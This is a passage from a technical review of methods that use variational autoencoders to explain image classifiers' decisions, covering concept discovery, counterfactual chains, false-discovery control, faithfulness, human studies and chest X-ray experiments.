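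A second test used Fashion-MNIST pictures of T-shirts, dresses and coats, with two causal latent variables and four others. The researchers replaced one variable at a time with a random draw from the prior and measured the classifier's accuracy on the decoded pictures. Accuracy fell substantially when they replaced a causal variable and barely changed when they replaced one of the others. They also reported accuracy on unaltered reconstructions, to separate the effect of changing a variable from the effect of passing a picture through the VAE.

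The influence in this test was 1.03 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three classes. From this, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues calculate that the two causal variables are enough to predict the classifier's answer at least 95% of the time. This figure applies to pictures that the VAE generates, so it does not cover details of real pictures that the VAE leaves out. A strong effect on the classifier is also not enough to make an explanation good. With a much smaller VAE, changing a causal variable still changed the classifier's output, but the decoded pictures only weakly resembled the training data.

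### Concepts that are present or absent

*Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation* (Tran, Akimoto and colleagues, 2021) tested this method on a classifier for the letters A to F, using ten variables, three of them causal. The most influential variable changed the bottom, middle and right strokes together. Lowering its value turned one D into a B and another D into a C, so the variable had no single meaning.

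One model represents each concept with an on-off switch multiplied by a continuous variable. For example, the switch might control whether a letter has a bottom stroke, and the continuous variable might control the stroke's length. Other continuous variables describe properties of the whole letter, such as skew. Training encourages only the switches to influence the classifier.

To measure the switches' influence, Tran and colleagues estimate from the data how often each combination of switches occurs, because some strokes appear together, as the bottom and middle strokes do in an E. In some runs that instead assumed the switches were independent, the estimated influence was high even though flipping them had little effect on how the classifier labelled test pictures. Estimating the combinations from the data gave a measure that agreed better with the actual effect.

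Two penalties make the concepts easier to understand. One penalises switches that change many pixels, and the other penalises switches that both add and remove ink. Without these penalties, a model trained on digits learned a switch that turned 4s, 7s and 9s into 1s. This switch had a large effect on the classifier but did not help explain why a picture counted as a 1. With the penalties, the model learned a switch for the top stroke, which distinguishes a 7 from a 1.

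On the letters, the method found binary concepts for the bottom, middle and right strokes. These could explain that the classifier read a letter as E because it had a bottom stroke (otherwise it would be an F), had a middle stroke (otherwise a C), and had no right stroke (otherwise a B). This is much easier to understand than a continuous latent dimension that changes all three strokes. But the penalties work because their designers already knew that strokes are sensible concepts for letters. The method also gives up some of the continuity that attracted people to VAEs, since the length of a stroke can vary smoothly but the concepts that explain the decision are either on or off.

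### A chain of changes from one class to another

*VAE-CE* (Poels and Menkovski, 2021) explains a decision by showing how to turn the picture into a member of another class, one concept at a time. For example, a series of pictures might show a shape losing one line and then gaining another.

The model has one group of latent variables for class information and another for everything else. A classifier takes only the first group as input. To separate the concepts within that group, Poels and Menkovski first train a critic on pairs of pictures labelled by whether they differ in exactly one concept. During the main training, the model decodes pairs of codes that differ in one latent variable, and the critic evaluates whether the decoded pictures also differ in one concept. A second critic evaluates whether the pictures look real, so that the decoder cannot pass the first critic's test with meaningless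 changes.

To explain a decision, the method finds a similar picture that the classifier confidently assigns to the other class. It then searches for the best order to replace the first picture's latent variables with the second's, scoring each step with both critics. The search covers every combination of replaced variables, so it grows quickly with the number of variables. Eight variables give 256 combinations and 6,305 possible steps between them.

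Poels and Menkovski tested this on synthetic pictures whose ten classes depended on which of eight lines were present. Knowing the lines let them construct the correct chains and measure the squared pixel error between each explanation and the closest correct chain. VAE-CE had an average error of 19.9. The best model without VAE-CE's components had an error of 25.4, even though it had a label for every line during training. A model trained on pairs that differed in one concept had an error of 26.2, or 23.2 with VAE-CE's search method. VAE-CE's training and search both seem to help.

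The extra training lowered the classifier's accuracy from 97.3% to 96.3% on the synthetic pictures and from 99.1% to 98.0% on MNIST. The MNIST chains were also noisier, and there were no correct chains to compare them with.

VAE-CE can explain only the classifier it was built with, not an existing one. It also needs pairs of pictures that show what counts as a single change. However, its concepts are inputs to the classifier, so the classifier certainly has access to them.

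### Limiting the number of irrelevant concepts

An explanation can include latent variables that have nothing to do with the class, even when each variable has a clear meaning. In *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs*, Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues (2023) try to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported concepts that are irrelevant.

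Their method gives each concept a fake copy, called a knockoff. The knockoffs have the same pattern of correlations as the real concepts, but the computer generates them without using the class labels. A linear model then predicts the class from the real concepts and knockoffs together. For concept j, the score is

Wⱼ = |weight of the concept| − |weight of its knockoff|.

An irrelevant concept is as likely to get a negative score as a positive one of the same size. The number of strongly negative scores therefore gives an estimate of how many of the strongly positive ones are due to chance. To keep the false discovery rate below q, the method chooses the smallest threshold t for which

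(1 + number of scores at or below −t)/(number of scores at or above t) ≤ q.

With q = 0.1, the method could report 20 concepts with scores above t if only one concept scored below −t, since (1 + 1)/20 = 0.1. The formula also implies that the method must report at least ten concepts or none at this setting, so for a VAE with ten latent variables it would have to report all of them or none.

Xu and colleagues first tested the method on CelebA codes with artificial class labels, so they knew which concepts were relevant. Its false discovery rate stayed below the target of 0.1, whereas a standard method that keeps every concept with a non-zero weight usually exceeded it.

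The guarantee was less useful on coloured MNIST digits with real labels. With an ordinary VAE, the method selected more than 80% of the latent variables, including ones for colour and brightness, which are irrelevant to the digit. A latent variable counts as irrelevant only if its true weight is exactly zero, but training usually leaves every variable slightly related to the class. Xu and colleagues therefore added a training penalty that pushes the classifier's weights towards zero. The method then selected fewer variables and rejected colour and brightness.

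The guarantee concerns which latent variables help a linear model predict the class labels, not whether a separate classifier uses them. To check whether one does, Xu and colleagues varied each latent variable from −3 to 3 and counted how often a separate digit classifier changed its answer. The selected variables tended to have larger effects. Knockoffs also do not help with variables that mix several properties. A variable that combines slant and stroke width is relevant if either property is, so the method can select it correctly and the analyst can still misname it.

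### How a VAE explanation can be unfaithful

An explanation is faithful if it describes how the classifier actually reaches its decision. Plausible explanations, which look reasonable to a person, may not be faithful. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) points out that an external encoder may be poorly aligned with the classifier it is meant to explain, and cites earlier advice to put faithfulness before plausibility.

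The VAE may discard information the classifier uses, such as the 10-pixel mark in the earlier example. Comparing the classifier's answers for each original picture and its reconstruction helps check for this. Comparing overall accuracy is less informative, because a classifier could be 90% accurate on both sets and still give different answers for up to 20% of the pictures. Even complete agreement would not prove that nothing is missing, since the classifier might use the mark only when other evidence is weak.

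The decoder can also produce pictures unlike any in the classifier's training data. VAE pictures are often blurred, and a classifier trained on sharp photographs may respond to the blur itself. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues argue that fitting their model to the data keeps decoded pictures realistic. But an analyst can still end up with codes that real pictures rarely have, because of latent holes and correlated latent variables. The classifier's response to a picture decoded from such a code may be weak evidence about its ordinary decisions.

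A VAE learns what varies in the data, whether or not the classifier uses it. Tran and colleagues give the example of sky, which appears in many photographs of planes but may not cause a classifier to answer "plane". If sky and plane have separate latent variables, changing the sky variable alone will show whether it affects the answer. If one latent variable controls both, the analyst may wrongly include sky in the explanation.

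### Tying the VAE more closely to the classifier

Using the classifier during training, as O'Shaughnessy and colleagues do, encourages the VAE to represent properties that affect the decision. But small, meaningless pixel changes can sometimes alter a classifier's decision, and a decoder trained to influence the classifier might learn to make them. The requirement to fit the data discourages this, and a critic that scores realism, like the one in VAE-CE, could help further.

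Building the classifier into the VAE avoids having to match two separate models. In *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)* (2024), the class depends on a linear score of the code, w·z + b, so the shortest path to a different decision runs along w. For example, if w = (3, 4) and the score is −5, adding 0.6 to the first latent variable and 0.8 to the second brings the score to 0. The picture decoded from the new code must also encode back to nearly the same code, or the classifier will not score it as intended. The resulting explanation is consistent with the model, but it changes two latent variables at once, so a person still has to work out what the change means.

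Another approach keeps the VAE and classifier separate but uses the classifier to define distances between codes. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) does this with a five-variable VAE and a classifier with a 24-dimensional internal representation. The search for a small change to the input then accounts for how the classifier represents that change. The method builds on a 2019 one by Shalmali Joshi and colleagues, which searches the latent space for the desired class while penalizing distance from the original input. The newer method may find more relevant paths, but it cannot restore details that the VAE never encoded.

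Researchers can also fit an autoencoder to the classifier's activations instead of the pictures, much as they do with language models. The latent variables then describe information the classifier has computed, and researchers can change the latent code, decode it into activations, and run the classifier's remaining layers on them. This avoids blurred pictures. However, a classifier can compute information that does not affect its answer, so the analyst still has to test each variable's effect. It is also harder to show a person what a change in activations means. Searching the embedding for concept directions, as Leemann and colleagues do, has the same advantage and difficulty.

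### What people understand

Explanations also have to make sense to the people who use them. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this by asking people to turn one picture into another by moving sliders for the latent variables. They expected people to do this more reliably if they understood what each slider did.

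They used dSprites, MNIST and a set of curves called Sinelines, each made by adding a straight line to a sine wave. The main experiments had 195 participants from the online platform Mechanical Turk, with 15 in each condition. Participants had to reach 90% agreement with the target on dSprites and Sinelines, or 75% on MNIST, and could skip a question after 30 or 45 seconds of trying. The table shows the average share of questions they solved with five latent variables:

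| Model | dSprites | Sinelines | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 15% | 34% | 38% |
| VAE | 51% | 63% | 40% |
| β-TCVAE | not tested | not tested | 62% |
| β-TCVAE with digit labels | not tested | not tested | 73% |
| True factors | 75% | 83% | none known |

The VAE was easier to use than the plain autoencoder on the two synthetic datasets, but hardly any better on MNIST, where participants rated it slightly harder (5.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6). Weighting total correlation more heavily seemed to help, and adding labels helped more. With only 15 people per condition, several of these differences are uncertain. After correcting for 435 statistical tests, Ross and colleagues found clear differences between the plain autoencoder and the true factors, but only marginal ones between the VAE and either of them.

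Reconstruction quality could have affected the results, because people have less to search through when a model can draw fewer different pictures. But it does not explain everything, since people did best with the true factors of Sinelines, which can reproduce every curve exactly.

The researchers also asked 13 students to think aloud while they worked, three on the synthetic data and ten on MNIST. One student noticed that two of the VAE's sliders moved a dSprites shape diagonally, as one would expect if they mixed horizontal and vertical position. On MNIST, all ten found the version with digit labels easier to understand than the plain autoencoder. They often gave its sliders similar names, but named the β-TCVAE's sliders less consistently.

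Static pictures were a poor test of understanding. In another task, participants saw examples of how one latent variable changed a picture and had to judge whether its value was low, medium or high in a new one. On Sinelines, they were right 81% of the time with the plain autoencoder and 65% with the true factors. The students said they had matched pictures by eye without working out what the variable meant. This is a problem for research on VAE explanations, which often uses static rows of decoded pictures as evidence that people can understand a concept.

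Ross and colleagues did not ask participants to explain a classifier, so their results show only whether people can understand the latent variables. This kind of explanation requires that understanding, but a person could understand a slider for stroke width and still be wrong about whether a classifier uses stroke width.

### Chest X-rays

These methods suit medicine because doctors need to know whether a classifier is responding to a disease or to something incidental. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2023), in *Learning disentangled representations for explainable chest X-ray classification using Dirichlet VAEs*, trained two VAEs on about 53,000 X-rays from the public CheXpert collection, one with the usual Gaussian prior and one with a Dirichlet prior, which favours codes where a few latent variables are large and most are close to 0. Each VAE had 1,024 latent variables, and four simple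 classifiers learned to predict from them whether an X-ray showed lung opacity, fluid around the lungs, a support device such as a tube, or no abnormality.

To explain a correct positive prediction, Harkness and colleagues varied the latent variable to which the classifier was most sensitive for that X-ray and examined the decoded images. With the Dirichlet prior, the changes for fluid around the lungs were mostly near the bottom of the lungs, where radiologists look for it. With the Gaussian prior, the changes were spread across the image and looked similar for every condition.

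The two models predicted almost equally well. Both had an AUROC of 0.87 for "no finding", and the Dirichlet model scored 0.01 or 0.02 higher on the other three labels. So a doctor could not have told from the predictions which model had more useful concepts.

Some changes also affected written annotations on the X-ray, the position of the shoulders, or support devices when the classifier was meant to detect something else. Harkness and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may rely on these features. Revealing such reliance could be the most valuable use of the method, since it gives doctors something specific to investigate.

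The researchers measured how well the classifiers predicted, but judged the explanations by looking at examples. They did not score how closely the changes matched regions that radiologists had marked. They also left out X-rays with more than one of the conditions, although such cases are common and harder to interpret. Varying one of the 1,024 latent variables may show only a small part of the evidence behind a prediction.

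### Testing whether the classifier uses a concept

The best test would take a real picture and change the property an explanation names, without using the VAE's decoder. On dSprites, for example, researchers could train one classifier to respond only to size and another only to position. They would give both to an analyst who had a VAE but did not know which property each classifier used. The analyst would name the concept behind each classifier's decisions and predict how its output would change after a specific edit. The researchers could then redraw the original shape with only that property changed and compare the classifier's new output with the prediction.

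In the earlier handwriting example, the analyst would predict that widening the strokes from 3 to 5 pixels raises the probability of "7" from 0.12 to 0.88. But a digit redrawn with wider strokes and the same slant would still get 0.12, so the explanation would fail.

A test of whether VAE concepts explain a classifier's decisions should be repeated with VAEs trained from different random seeds. It should also include a classifier that depends on a detail too small for the VAE to encode. For that classifier, a good method would show that its concepts can't account for the decisions, instead of attributing them to the nearest available concept. As a baseline, researchers could compare the concepts with random directions in the latent space that change as many pixels.

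Real data make this harder, but some properties are easy to change. If a VAE suggests that an X-ray classifier relies on written annotations, researchers can erase the annotations from the original X-rays and check whether the classifier's predictions change by the expected amount. They could then show the explanation to some doctors but not to others, and ask both groups to predict the classifier's answers on new X-rays. If the explanation is useful, the doctors who saw it should be more accurate.
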